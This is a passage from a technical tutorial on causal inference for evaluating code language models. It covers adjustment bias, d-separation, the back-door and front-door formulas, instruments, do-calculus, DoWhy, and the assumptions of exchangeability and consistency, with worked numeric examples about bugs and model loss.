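A researcher might want the +0.04, the effect of deleting comments apart from the change in length, but adjusting for length may still give the wrong answer. A 400-token text without comments contains 400 tokens of code, while one with a 60-token comment contains only 340. Comparing texts of equal length therefore compares larger methods with smaller ones, and the amount of code may also affect the loss. Cinelli and colleagues show that, in a linear model with this structure, adjustment can produce an apparent direct effect where none exists. Holding the amount of code fixed as well doesn't help, because every text compared would then have the same length of comments, so texts with comments could not be compared with texts without them.

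This mistake is easier to avoid if the graph has separate nodes for the size of the code before the treatment and the length of the text the model receives. The first can be a confounder, and the second can be a mediator.

### Adjustments that add bias

Adjusting for a collider can create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose bugs have no effect on the loss, and a set of 400 methods has 100 in each combination of bug or no bug and high or low loss. A review tool flags every method that has a bug, a high loss or both. Among the 200 flagged methods with bugs, half have a high loss. Among the 100 flagged methods without bugs, all have a high loss, because a method without a bug is flagged only if its loss is high. A researcher who studies only flagged methods would conclude that bugs lower the loss.

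The choice of dataset can cause this without any deliberate adjustment. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues warn that studies of GitHub often use projects that are unusually successful or well maintained. Suppose bugs make a project less popular, while clear code makes it more popular and also easier to predict. The graph then contains T → popularity ← clarity → Y. Among popular projects, the buggy ones tend to have clearer code, because clarity helped them become popular despite the bugs. This can make bugs look harmless or even helpful.

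Cinelli and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a puzzle in medicine. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of death, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship reverses. When a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

They also give a formula for the size of the bias in linear models, where every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Let b be the true effect of T on Y. Let p, q and r be the strengths of the arrows from bugs to popularity, from clarity to popularity and from clarity to the loss. If a researcher adjusts for popularity, the estimate becomes

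b − pqr / (1 − p²)

With b = 0, p = −0.5, q = 0.5 and r = −0.5, the result is −0.17, so bugs appear to lower the loss. Analysing only popular projects also causes bias, though its size and sign may differ.

Adjusting for variables whose values were fixed before the treatment is not always safe, although many textbooks recommend it. For instance, adjusting for an instrument increases the bias from any remaining confounding. In the linear case, if the arrow from the instrument to the treatment has strength z, adjustment multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − z²), or about 2.8 when z is 0.8. The instrument explains much of the variation in the treatment, so the hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of what is left after adjustment.

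A variable can also be a collider without any effect from T or Y. Suppose careful programmers write fewer bugs and are more likely to describe a method in the project's manual. Methods on obscure subjects are also more likely to appear in the manual, and are harder to predict. The graph then contains

T ← care → manual ← subject → Y

The collider in the middle blocks this path unless the analysis adjusts for it. Comparing only methods that appear in the manual opens the path, even if the manual came before the bug. Cinelli and colleagues call the result M-bias, after the shape of the graph. The bias is often small because it depends on the product of four arrow strengths. If each strength is 0.5, the estimate shifts by about 0.07.

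A variable that affects only the outcome is a useful control, since adjusting for it reduces noise without adding bias. A good set of controls blocks every non-causal path between T and Y, leaves the causal paths open and opens no new paths. Software can find such a set, but only after someone has drawn the graph.

### What a graph implies about the data

The rule for deciding which variables should be independent is called d-separation. A path between two variables is blocked if at least one of these conditions holds:

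- The path contains a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), and the analysis adjusts for B.
- The path contains a collider (A → B ← C), and the analysis adjusts for neither B nor anything that B affects.

If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and the graph implies that they are independent given the adjusted variables.

Suppose a deadline, D, affects the loss only by causing bugs. With Z for complexity, the graph is

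```
D → T → Y
Z → T
Z → Y
```

D and Z should be independent without adjustment, because both paths between them, D → T ← Z and D → T → Y ← Z, contain a collider.

D and Y are also connected by two paths. Adjusting for T blocks the chain D → T → Y but opens D → T ← Z → Y, where T is a collider. Among buggy methods, those written without deadline pressure are more likely to be complex, since a deadline doesn't explain their bugs. Adjusting for Z as well blocks the second path, so the graph implies that D and Y are independent given T and Z.

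Data can contradict both implications. For example, if methods written just before a deadline have a higher loss than other methods with the same complexity and bug status, the graph is wrong. One possible explanation is that the deadline also led to worse names, which would add an arrow from D to Y. Another is that bugs and loss share a hidden cause, because adjusting for T would then open a path from D through that cause to Y.

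A graph that is consistent with the data may still be wrong, because different graphs can imply the same independences. For example, the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C both imply only that A and C are independent given B.

Some graphs have no testable implications. If we remove D, the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independences and no data could contradict it. Palacio and colleagues say they accept or reject graphs by testing implied independences, and that all seven of their graphs passed. For a graph with only a treatment, an outcome and one group of confounders, this check provides no evidence, since the graph would pass with any data.

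Researchers can also check missing arrows against how they ran the experiment. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' graph has no arrow from the automaton to the trained model, so the automaton should affect the model only through the dataset. But they trained the networks to match the automaton's exact probabilities for each next symbol, which are more informative than the strings alone. Unless "dataset" includes those probabilities, the graph needs an arrow from the automaton to the model. The missing arrow does no harm here because their intervention keeps the mix of automata the same at every count, which prevents the automaton from confounding the result along either path.

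### Vetting a graph with correlations

Both doCode and CausalSE use correlations to support their graphs. doCode measures how strongly each candidate confounder is associated with the treatment and with the outcome. CausalSE examines the sign and size of the correlation between every pair of variables, then checks for arrows that contradict logic or the order of events, such as an arrow from the model's score to the number of lines in the code being scored. The researcher removes or reverses arrows until the graph is plausible and fits the correlations.

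A correlation can't determine the direction of an arrow, because it is the same both ways. Palacio and colleagues illustrate this with bugs and accuracy, whose joint probability can be written in two ways:

p(bug) p(accuracy | bug) = p(accuracy) p(bug | accuracy)

The data fit an arrow from the bug to the model's accuracy and an arrow in the opposite direction equally well. We know from how the experiment works that the model's accuracy didn't cause the bug in its input.

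Correlations with both treatment and outcome don't prove that a variable is a confounder either. Mediators and colliders usually have such correlations too, as does the project manual in the M-bias example. In CausalSE's case study, longer snippets are correlated with longer prompts because the templates include parts of the snippet, so the correlation is no evidence that snippet length affects the choice of template.

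A confounder can also be uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppose longer methods have more bugs (arrow strength 0.5), and bugs raise the mean loss per token (0.4). Length also lowers the loss directly (−0.2), because later tokens have more context. The correlation between length and loss is then −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. A researcher who dropped length for this reason would estimate the effect of bugs as 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, instead of 0.4.

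In doCode's bug experiment, the number of tokens correlates strongly with the loss of two of the three models. But buggy and fixed code have almost the same distribution of token counts, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.06 (0 means identical), as expected in a dataset that pairs buggy methods with their fixes. Token count can therefore cause little confounding there, although Palacio and colleagues suggest it may explain the gap between the association they found and the near-zero causal effect they estimated.

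Both groups use domain knowledge as well as correlations. Palacio and colleagues present correlations as quantitative support for domain knowledge, and acknowledge that causal theory doesn't require them. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues argue that experts need data because software variables can be related in so many ways, and intuitions about them can be incomplete or misleading. They also argue that algorithms for finding graphs in data require expert input, because the algorithms can't guarantee a correct graph and a single reversed or missing arrow can change which variables to adjust for. So in CausalSE, experts define the treatment, outcome and confounders, algorithms may suggest graphs, and experts reject implausible arrows. Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) caution in *Shaky Structures* that graphs drawn by hand may not be a reliable ground truth either.

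Combining correlations with knowledge of how the code and the scores came about makes sense as long as the correlations are used mainly to find contradictions. For example, CausalSE's data show strong correlations between lines of code, tokens and identifiers. A graph that showed these as separate confounders, with no arrows or common causes between them, would wrongly imply that they are independent. The directions of the arrows have to come mostly from knowledge of how the data arose. For code models, researchers know the steps from the text to the score very well because they run those steps themselves, but they know much less about the steps from programmers to the text.

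## Deriving the estimand from the graph

The ATE compares the mean outcome under do(T = 1) with the mean under do(T = 0). To estimate it from observational data, a researcher has to rewrite it without "do", using only steps that the causal graph permits. The resulting expression is the statistical estimand. Most studies of code models adjust for measured confounders, but other methods can work when an important confounder is unmeasured.

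### The back-door criterion

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives a graphical test for whether adjusting for a set of variables Z removes confounding. Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of T on Y if it meets two conditions:

- Z contains no descendant of T, meaning no variable that T affects directly or indirectly.
- Z blocks every back-door path between T and Y.

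More than one set can qualify. The earlier example of inexperienced programmers, who may write more bugs and choose more confusing names, contains the path

T ← experience → names → Y

Adjusting for either experience or names blocks this path. If no hidden factor affects two variables in the graph, the direct causes of T always form a valid adjustment set. Palacio and colleagues adjust for these causes to define treatment effects in doCode. Few datasets of repository bugs record all of them, so it may be easier to block the path at the names. But if experience also affects the layout of the code, and layout affects the loss, the researcher has to block the path through layout too.

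### The adjustment formula

Suppose the length of a method, Z, satisfies the criterion for the bug question. The distribution of the potential outcome Y(t) is then

```
p(Y(t) = y) = Σ_z p(Y(t) = y | z) p(z)            (1)
            = Σ_z p(Y(t) = y | T = t, z) p(z)     (2)
            = Σ_z p(Y = y | T = t, z) p(z)        (3)
```

Line 1 is the law of total probability and needs no causal assumption. It splits the methods by length and averages over the lengths.

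Line 2 uses exchangeability, which requires methods of equal length to have the same distribution of Y(t) whether or not they contain the bug. If the graph is correct, the back-door criterion guarantees this.

Line 3 uses consistency, which means the outcome we observe for a method with T = t is its potential outcome Y(t). The formula also needs positivity, because p(y | t, z) is undefined if no method of length z has treatment t. Writing Y(t) for a single method assumes no interference, since the outcome would otherwise also depend on the treatment of other methods.

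*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks that estimate causal effects, justifies the formula with essentially the same assumptions. It treats exchangeability, which it calls ignorability, as untestable in practice.

Palacio and colleagues describe exchangeability correctly in words, but their formula, Y ⊥ Z | T, swaps Z and T. As written, this means length is unrelated to the outcome among methods with the same bug status. Then p(y | t, z) would equal p(y | t), so adjusting for length would change nothing.

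The graph leads to the adjustment formula by another route. With arrows from Z to T and from both to Y, the joint distribution is

p(z, t, y) = p(z) p(t | z) p(y | t, z)

An intervention on T removes the factor p(t | z), because length no longer influences whether the method has a bug. Summing the remaining factors over z gives

p(y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z)

Ordinary conditioning instead weights the lengths by their shares among methods that happen to have treatment t:

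p(y | t) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z | t)

### A worked example

An invented corpus has 500 short methods, of which 20% are buggy, and 500 long ones, of which 60% are buggy. The outcome is accuracy, the share of predictions the model gets right. T = 1 means a method is buggy, and T = 0 means it is fixed.

| Methods | Number | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short, buggy | 100 | 0.70 |
| Short, fixed | 400 | 0.74 |
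| Long, buggy | 300 | 0.40 |
| Long, fixed | 200 | 0.44 |

The unadjusted means are

- buggy: (100 × 0.70 + 300 × 0.40) / 400 = 0.475
- fixed: (400 × 0.74 + 200 × 0.44) / 600 = 0.640

The raw difference is −0.165. To adjust for length, we give short and long methods a weight of one half each, which is their share of the corpus:

- buggy: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55
- fixed: 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.59

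The adjusted difference is −0.04, which is the ATE if length is the only confounder. The other 0.125 of the raw gap comes from length, because three quarters of the buggy methods are long, compared with one third of the fixed ones.

### The same estimand by weighting

Multiplying and dividing each term of the adjustment formula by p(t | z) gives

p(y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(y, t, z) / p(t | z)

The denominator is the probability that a method of length z has treatment t. For T = 1, statisticians call this the propensity score, e(z) = p(T = 1 | z). The two mean potential outcomes are then

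E[Y(1)] = E[T Y / e(Z)]

E[Y(0)] = E[(1 − T) Y / (1 − e(Z))]

Each method's weight is the inverse of the probability of its bug status, given its length. 20% of short methods are buggy, so each buggy short method gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5.

| Methods | Number | Probability of this bug status | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, buggy | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |
| Short, fixed | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 |
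| Long, buggy | 300 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 500 |
| Long, fixed | 200 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 500 |

After weighting, buggy and fixed methods have the same mix of lengths. Their mean accuracies are

- buggy: (500 × 0.70 + 500 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 0.55
- fixed: (500 × 0.74 + 500 × 0.44) / 1,000 = 0.59

The difference is again −0.04. Dividing by p(t | z) cancels the factor that an intervention would remove from the joint distribution, so weighting and adjustment express the same estimand.

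doCode uses propensity scores for two-valued treatments, matching buggy and fixed code with similar scores. This may be easier than modelling the outcome when there are many confounders, but Pearl stresses that propensity methods only estimate the adjustment formula and can't be expected to reduce bias if Z fails the back-door criterion. If programmers' experience confounds the comparison in some way that length doesn't capture, matching on length leaves that bias in place.

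### The front-door formula

Sometimes a researcher can identify an effect without measuring the confounder, by measuring a mediator M instead. Pearl's front-door criterion has three conditions:

- M intercepts every directed path from T to Y.
- There is no open back-door path from T to M.
- T blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The formula is

p(y | do(t)) = Σ_m p(m | t) Σ_t′ p(y | t′, m) p(t′)

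The inner sum adjusts for T to give the effect of M on Y, and the outer sum combines this with the effect of T on M. Because t′ takes both treatment values whatever the value of t, both values of T must occur with every relevant value of M.

For a code example, suppose a programming assistant's prompt includes the method the programmer is writing, plus any warning from a bug-finding tool about a helper function in another file. The prompt doesn't include the helper's code. T is whether the helper has a bug, M is whether there is a warning, and Y is the model's loss on a fixed continuation of the method. Unrecorded features of the project affect both the number of bugs and how predictable its code is:

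```
T → M → Y
T ← project → Y
```

Let 40% of helpers have a bug. The tool warns about 80% of the buggy helpers and 10% of the others, and the mean losses are:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Helper without a bug | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Helper with a bug | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The raw difference in loss between prompts with buggy and bug-free helpers is 1.46 − 1.02 = 0.44. After adjustment for whether the helper is buggy (T), the mean loss is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.32 with a warning and 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.12 without one, so a warning raises the loss by 0.20. Since a bug raises the probability of a warning by 0.70, the bug's effect on the loss is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The remaining 0.30 of the raw difference is due to confounding by the project.

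This example is not very plausible with a real bug-finding tool. These tools tend to raise more false alarms on complex code, so the project's complexity would affect M as well as T and Y, which violates the second and third conditions. The first condition is easier to defend because researchers can inspect how the software builds the prompt. But a programmer who knows that a helper is unreliable may write the calling method differently, which gives the bug a second path to the loss.

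The conditions would hold if the assistant showed warnings at random, with a probability that depended only on whether the helper had a bug. But a researcher with that much control could usually add or remove warnings and run the model again. The formula is therefore most useful for logs from a system that nobody can rerun. Palacio and colleagues list the front-door criterion among doCode's options but don't use it in their case study.

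### Instruments

An instrument, I, is another way to deal with a hidden confounder. It has to meet three conditions:

- I affects T.
- I affects Y only through T.
- I shares no unmeasured cause with Y.

Palacio and colleagues describe instruments as variables with a direct effect only on the treatment. This description covers the first two conditions but not the third.

Suppose the effect is linear and the same for every unit, so Y = bT + U, where U contains everything else that affects the outcome. Taking the covariance of both sides with I gives

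Cov(I, Y) = b Cov(I, T) + Cov(I, U)

The last term is zero if I is a valid instrument, so

b = Cov(I, Y) / Cov(I, T)

For an instrument with two values, this is the difference in the mean outcome divided by the difference in the share treated:

b = (E[Y | I = 1] − E[Y | I = 0]) / (E[T | I = 1] − E[T | I = 0])

Suppose researchers ask a rewriting tool to add comments to a random half of their snippets. The tool doesn't always comply, and some snippets have comments anyway. Let I be the random request, T whether the final snippet has a comment, and Y the mean loss on the original code tokens. The tool may be more likely to comment on code that is also easy to predict, so comparing snippets with and without comments would be misleading. If the request raises the share with comments from 10% to 60% and lowers the mean loss from 1.00 to 0.95, the ratio of the change in loss to the change in share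 is −0.05 / 0.50 = −0.10.

If comments have the same effect on every snippet, −0.10 is the ATE. Otherwise, it generally isn't. Suppose instead that the request never prevents a snippet from having a comment it would otherwise have had. Then 10% of snippets have a comment with or without the request, 40% have none either way, and 50% have one only because of the request. The request can change the loss only in the last group, so the average effect of comments in that group is −0.05 / 0.50 = −0.10.

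The average effect on all snippets (the ATE) could differ. If comments had no effect on the other half, the ATE would be −0.05. If they raised the loss there by 0.10 on average, the ATE would be zero. A difference is likely if the tool adds comments mainly where it has something useful to explain.

Random requests satisfy the third condition but don't guarantee the second. The tool might also rename variables when asked for comments, which would give the request another path to the loss. Researchers can check for this by comparing the code before and after rewriting, and restore any code tokens the tool changed.

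### Do-calculus

Do-calculus is a set of three rules for removing "do" from an expression, and both the back-door and front-door formulas can be derived from them. In the table below, T, Y, Z and W can be single variables or sets. To apply a rule, a researcher deletes the listed arrows from the graph and checks that T and W d-separate Y from Z in the remaining graph.

| Rule | Equation | Arrows to delete |
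|---|---|---|
| 1. Add or drop an observation | p(y given do(t), z, w) = p(y given do(t), w) | Into T |
| 2. Exchange an intervention and an observation | p(y given do(t), do(z), w) = p(y given do(t), z, w) | Into T and out of Z |
| 3. Add or drop an intervention | p(y given do(t), do(z), w) = p(y given do(t), w) | Into T, and into those variables in Z that are not ancestors of W once the arrows into T are gone |

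Deleting arrows into T represents the intervention on T. In rule 2, deleting arrows out of Z leaves only back-door paths between Z and Y. If none of these paths is open, observing Z = z and setting Z to z give the same distribution of Y.

The front-door formula for the bug-warning example takes five steps:

```
p(y | do(t))    = Σ_m p(m | do(t)) p(y | do(t), m)   total probability
p(m | do(t))    = p(m | t)                           rule 2
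p(y | do(t), m) = p(y | do(t), do(m))                rule 2
                = p(y | do(m))                       rule 3
                = Σ_t′ p(y | t′, m) p(t′)            back-door, adjusting for T
```

The second step works because nothing confounds the bug and the warning. The third works because, once we have set T, nothing confounds the warning and the loss. In the fourth step, setting the bug no longer matters once we have set the warning, because the bug affects the loss only through the warning. Substituting the second and fifth lines into the first gives the front-door formula.

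When Pearl published the rules, he left open whether they could derive every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that they can. If a graph and observational data determine an effect, some sequence of the rules turns it into an expression without "do", so if no such sequence exists, no other method can identify the effect from the graph and the data alone.

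The rules of do-calculus don't specify the order in which to apply them. Researchers can instead use the ID algorithm, which either finds an expression for the causal effect or returns a hedge, a structure in the graph that makes identification impossible. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes software that implements the algorithm. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) extends the method to conditional effects, such as the effect of a bug among long methods only.

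*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) reaffirms that do-calculus is complete for the standard problem and two established extensions. The incompleteness in its title concerns a different problem, universal identifiability.

Although do-calculus is complete, an effect it can't identify may still be identifiable under stronger assumptions. For example, if T and Y have a hidden confounder, do-calculus can't derive the ATE even with a valid instrument. The ratio formula identifies the ATE when the effect is linear and constant, but a causal graph can't express that restriction.

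### Effects the graph does not determine

The simplest unidentifiable graph has an arrow from T to Y and a hidden common cause of both. Suppose a company publishes the bug status of each method and the model's accuracy on it, but not the code. Outsiders can't adjust for length or complexity, so they can't identify the effect.

More generally, an effect is unidentifiable if a hidden cause affects both T and a variable that T directly affects on the way to Y. The front-door graph avoids this because the hidden features of the project don't affect the warning. Adding an arrow to a graph can never make an effect identifiable without further assumptions, because it permits more causal models. Measuring a variable in the middle of an existing arrow can help, as in the front-door formula.

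Data can still limit the possible values of an unidentifiable effect. Suppose the length of the methods in the worked example is missing. We know that 40% of the methods are buggy and have a mean accuracy of 0.475. If the other 60% had been buggy too, their mean accuracy could have been anything from 0 to 1. So E[Y(1)] lies between

- 0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.19
- 0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.79

By the same reasoning, E[Y(0)] lies between 0.384 and 0.784. The ATE is therefore between 0.19 − 0.784 = −0.594 and 0.79 − 0.384 = 0.406. The interval contains the correct value of −0.04 but doesn't determine whether bugs help or harm. With a larger sample, we could estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but they wouldn't get closer together. If the outcome is cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, this method gives no finite bounds.

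An instrument can narrow the interval. In the comment example, 40% of snippets with the request have no comment, and 10% of snippets without the request have a comment. If the outcome is accuracy, the first group's contribution to E[Y(1)] and the second group's contribution to E[Y(0)] are unknown, so the interval for the ATE is at most 0.5 wide, compared with 1.0 without an instrument. Pearl describes exact bounds for this setting, which he and Alexander Balke derived by considering every way a unit's treatment could respond to the instrument and its outcome to the treatment. For some data, the upper and lower bounds are equal, which gives a single value for the ATE.

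Further experiments can identify an effect that could otherwise only be bounded. The most direct experiment randomizes T itself, which removes every arrow into it. If that is too expensive, Pearl shows that randomizing another variable can sometimes be enough. His example is controlling people's diet to learn how cholesterol affects heart disease. This requires that diet affect the heart only through cholesterol, and that the effect of cholesterol be identifiable once the experimenter controls diet. For code models, a developer might randomize a filter that changes the share of commented code in the training data. The filter would probably also change which projects the model learns from, so the first condition would be hard to meet.

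Experimental data also need to match the effect being estimated. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, simulated a hidden confounder and trained a neural network to estimate the effect of raising a treatment by one unit from its natural value. For their experimental data, they set the treatment at random within a fixed range. Mixing these data with observational data greatly improved the estimates, especially when confounding was strong. But experimental data alone gave worse estimates than observational data alone, because the treatment had a different distribution in the experiment. Similarly, an experiment that only reverses operators may not give a good estimate of the effect of the bugs programmers usually write.

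### What DoWhy derives

DoWhy automates the search for a statistical estimand. The *dowhy.causal_identifier package* documentation from PyWhy, the organization that maintains DoWhy, describes the inputs as a graph and the names of the treatment, outcome and observed variables. For an ATE, the standard function looks for back-door sets, instruments and front-door variables, and returns an expression if it finds any of them. Users can also choose the ID algorithm, which can find expressions that don't fit any of these patterns.

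When several back-door sets are valid, DoWhy's default method first finds the largest, which is usually fast, according to PyWhy's *Backdoor criterion*. It then looks for a small one and returns the set with the fewest variables. Users can also ask for all valid sets. If the graph is correct, each set gives the same answer in an infinitely large sample, but some give noisier estimates.

DoWhy doesn't check whether the graph is correct. In the worked example, if the graph shows length affecting both bugs and accuracy, DoWhy would adjust for length and the result would be −0.04. Another researcher might believe that bugs make methods longer, because programmers add code to work around them, and so reverse the arrow between length and bugs. DoWhy would then not adjust for length, and the result would be −0.165. Both derivations are valid for their graphs, and the data fit both graphs equally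 well.

Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021), in *DoWhy: Addressing Challenges in Expressing and Validating Causal Assumptions*, give a similar example with simulated data. The true effect is 10, but an analyst who mistakes a mediator for a confounder adjusts for it and gets an estimate of zero, with a narrow confidence interval that doesn't reveal the mistake. They recommend trying several plausible graphs to see how much the estimate depends on the choice of graph.

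The graph alone doesn't identify the ATE from an instrument, even though DoWhy includes instruments in its search for a "nonparametric" ATE, meaning one that requires no assumptions about the form of the effect. If DoWhy returns an instrumental-variable expression, the researcher has to justify assuming a constant effect or interpret the result as an effect on a subgroup.

Most of the work in doCode is therefore drawing the graph. Its standard graph has a treatment, an outcome, measured confounders and sometimes an instrument, but no hidden confounders. Adjusting for the measured confounders always identifies the effect in such a graph, so a successful derivation is no evidence that the researcher has measured the right variables.

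### Identification with limited data

Identification assumes we know the distribution of the data exactly, but the worked example has only 1,000 methods. If the model made one prediction per method, each scored right or wrong, a 95% confidence interval around the adjusted effect of −0.04 would run from about −0.11 to 0.03. The effect is identifiable, but this sample is too small to determine whether it differs from zero.

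Bynum and colleagues propose a definition of identifiability that includes such limits. The researcher chooses a probability distribution over causal models, a class of possible estimators, a sample size, an acceptable error, ε, and an acceptable failure rate, δ. An effect is computationally identifiable if some estimator in the class comes within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. To look for such an estimator, they simulate many causal models, generate a dataset from each and train a neural network to predict the effect from the dataset. They then measure how often the network's error on new simulations is within ε.

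This can help with choices that the graph leaves open. In one example, a graph has three valid adjustment sets, but whether it is better to adjust for nothing or for two variables depends on the strengths of the arrows. With simple two-valued variables and 1,000 observations, adjusting for both gave the smallest typical error, 0.0425 against 0.0444 for no adjustment. With more complicated simulated relationships, no adjustment was slightly better, at 0.902 against 0.922.

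The method can't replace a causal argument, because the answer depends on which causal models the researcher simulates. If bugs cause failures in nearly all of those models, with no other source of association between the two, the network will learn to treat the association as causal, and the effect will appear identifiable even if real code has hidden confounders.

A failed search is also weak evidence that an effect is unidentifiable. When Bynum and colleagues estimated effects on individual units from the same kind of data, one network explained 47% of the variation in the true effects and another explained 89%. In some settings, a larger dataset made these estimates substantially worse. Xia and colleagues use a test closer to the usual definition of identification. They check whether all neural causal models that share the graph and fit the data give the same effect.

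## The assumptions that link the estimand to data

An adjusted comparison of buggy and bug-free code gives a causal effect only if four assumptions hold: exchangeability, consistency, positivity and no interference. In *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) explain that researchers usually analyse observational data as if treatment had been assigned at random among units with the same values of the measured variables. They call the conditions for this "often heroic". An ideal randomized experiment meets them by design. Studies of code models usually fall between observational studies and ideal experiments, because researchers control how they query the model but often rely on bugs that other people wrote.

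### Exchangeability

Exchangeability given Z means that

Y(t) ⊥ T | Z for each t

where ⊥ stands for "is independent of". For the ATE, it is enough that buggy and bug-free methods with the same Z have the same mean Y(t).

Exchangeability, the assumption that the potential outcomes are independent of T, is different from assuming that the observed outcome Y is independent of T. If a bug raises the loss, the observed loss depends on whether the bug is there, even in a perfect experiment. Hernán and Robins compare a potential outcome to a person's genes, which are the same whatever treatment they later receive. For a frozen code model, the model's weights and the buggy text determine Y(1), whether or not anyone inserts the bug.

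Exchangeability can fail overall but hold within classes. For example, if a tool randomly inserts bugs into 75% of long methods and 50% of short ones, buggy and bug-free methods are comparable only after adjusting for length.

In found code, programmers differ in ways that length doesn't capture. Suppose that, among methods of equal length, 60% of the buggy ones have vague variable names, compared with 20% of the bug-free ones. Vague names raise the loss by 0.50 and the bug raises it by 0.05. The difference after adjusting for length is

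0.05 + 0.50 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25

so the estimate is five times the true effect. Sensitivity analysis uses calculations like this to ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

The analysis does not need to adjust for an instrument, such as the day of the week if programmers write more bugs on Fridays but their Friday code is otherwise the same.

Observational data can't confirm exchangeability, because they don't include the loss that bug-free methods would have had with the bug.

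### The condition printed in doCode

Palacio and colleagues swap Z and T in this condition and print it as Y ⊥ Z | T. Neither version implies the other.

In the worked example of short and long methods, accuracy depends on length among the buggy methods, so the printed condition is false. But if length is the only confounder, exchangeability holds and adjusting for length gives the correct effect.

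The printed condition can also hold when adjustment gives the wrong answer. In the earlier model B (T := U, Y := U), a hidden coin toss U caused both the bug and the failed completion. If Z is a separate, independent coin toss, Y ⊥ Z | T holds, but adjusting for Z gives an effect of 1 when the true effect is 0. Exchangeability given Z fails because Y(1) and T both equal U.

Unlike exchangeability, the printed condition involves only observed variables, so data can contradict it. Palacio and colleagues' own data do, since the loss of one of their GPT-2 models is strongly correlated with the number of tokens both among buggy methods and among fixed ones.

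The paper defines exchangeability correctly in words, but then adds that the effects of hidden confounders "are ignored". Exchangeability requires that no hidden confounding remain after adjustment, and any that does remain can't safely be ignored. The misprint probably didn't affect the paper's estimates, because its adjustment formula is correct and the DoWhy software works from the causal graph.

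### Consistency and the many kinds of bug

Consistency means that

if T = t, then Y = Y(t)

This requires Y(1) to have a definite value, even though it seems true by definition. Hernán and Robins point out that a heart transplant trial needs a protocol specifying the surgical technique, anaesthesia and drugs, because otherwise each doctor might give a different version of the treatment.

"Buggy" is at least as vague, since it could mean a reversed operator, a missing null check or a loop that stops one step early, and each could affect the model differently. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, handle this by writing the potential outcome as Y(t, k), where k is the version of treatment t. If every version gives the same outcome, we can drop k and write Y(t). Otherwise, consistency requires only that Y = Y(t, k) for a unit that received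 version k of treatment t.

Consistency is easy to defend when the treatment is an exact piece of text, and harder when different texts are given the same label. Hernán and Robins argue that "the effect of obesity" on heart attacks is poorly defined, because losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness could affect the risk differently. But if the outcome is whether an employer offers an interview after seeing a photograph, how the applicant gained the weight doesn't matter, because the employer sees only their appearance. Likewise, a code model has the same loss on two identical files, even if a tired programmer wrote one and an automated tool produced the other.

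One solution is to define each kind of bug as a separate treatment. This makes the question precise, but there may be too few examples of each kind, and many datasets don't record the kind.

### When a mixture of bugs is a usable treatment

An average over kinds of bug can still be a well-defined causal effect. The conditions for this depend on whether the label or the version comes first.

In found code, the version comes first. A programmer writes a particular text, and someone later labels it buggy or bug-free. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of exercise, where people exercise for some number of minutes and a researcher then divides them into those above and below 30 minutes. They prove that, if K is the version and Y(k) ⊥ K | Z, the ordinary adjustment formula gives

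Σ_z Σ_k E[Y(k) | z] p(k | T = 1, z) p(z) − Σ_z Σ_k E[Y(k) | z] p(k | T = 0, z) p(z)

This is the result of an imaginary experiment. Within each class of Z, one group of methods gets versions drawn at random from the buggy versions in that class, and the other gets versions drawn from the bug-free ones.

Suppose reversed operators raise the loss by 0.02 and missing checks raise it by 0.30, whatever the method. In a corpus where 80% of the bugs are reversed operators and 20% are missing checks, the average effect of "a bug" is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076. In a corpus with shares of 30% and 70%, it is 0.216. Both numbers are correct, although no single bug has either effect. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes a similar point about "starting breastfeeding", which can lead to very different durations and types of feeding. If the versions of a treatment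 differ in their effects, as these two types of bug do, it is hard to predict how well a result will carry over to a new setting.

When a researcher's tool first decides whether to insert a bug and then chooses which one, the treatment comes before the version. The ordinary formula again gives the average effect under the tool's way of choosing bugs, even if the researcher has no record of which bug each snippet received. But the researcher has to adjust for anything that affects both the treatment and the version, even if it has no other effect on the outcome.

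VanderWeele and Hernán give an example in which a health plan affects both who has surgery and which surgeon operates. The chance of a good outcome is 0.7 with one surgeon, 0.9 with the other and 0.5 without surgery. If everyone had surgery, the average benefit would be 0.286. The unadjusted comparison gives 0.271, because the plan that pays for more surgery also sends more patients to the less successful surgeon. A bug-insertion tool could cause the same bias if each project had its own settings for the number and kinds of bugs to insert.

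The average is useful if its mix of bugs resembles the mix in the code the researcher cares about. For example, the developer of a programming assistant could use a representative sample of users' bugs to estimate how much those bugs harm the assistant's completions. The same average would be a poor guide to whether the model responds to reversed operators. It can also hide opposing effects. For example, comments might lower the loss on average even though outdated comments raise it.

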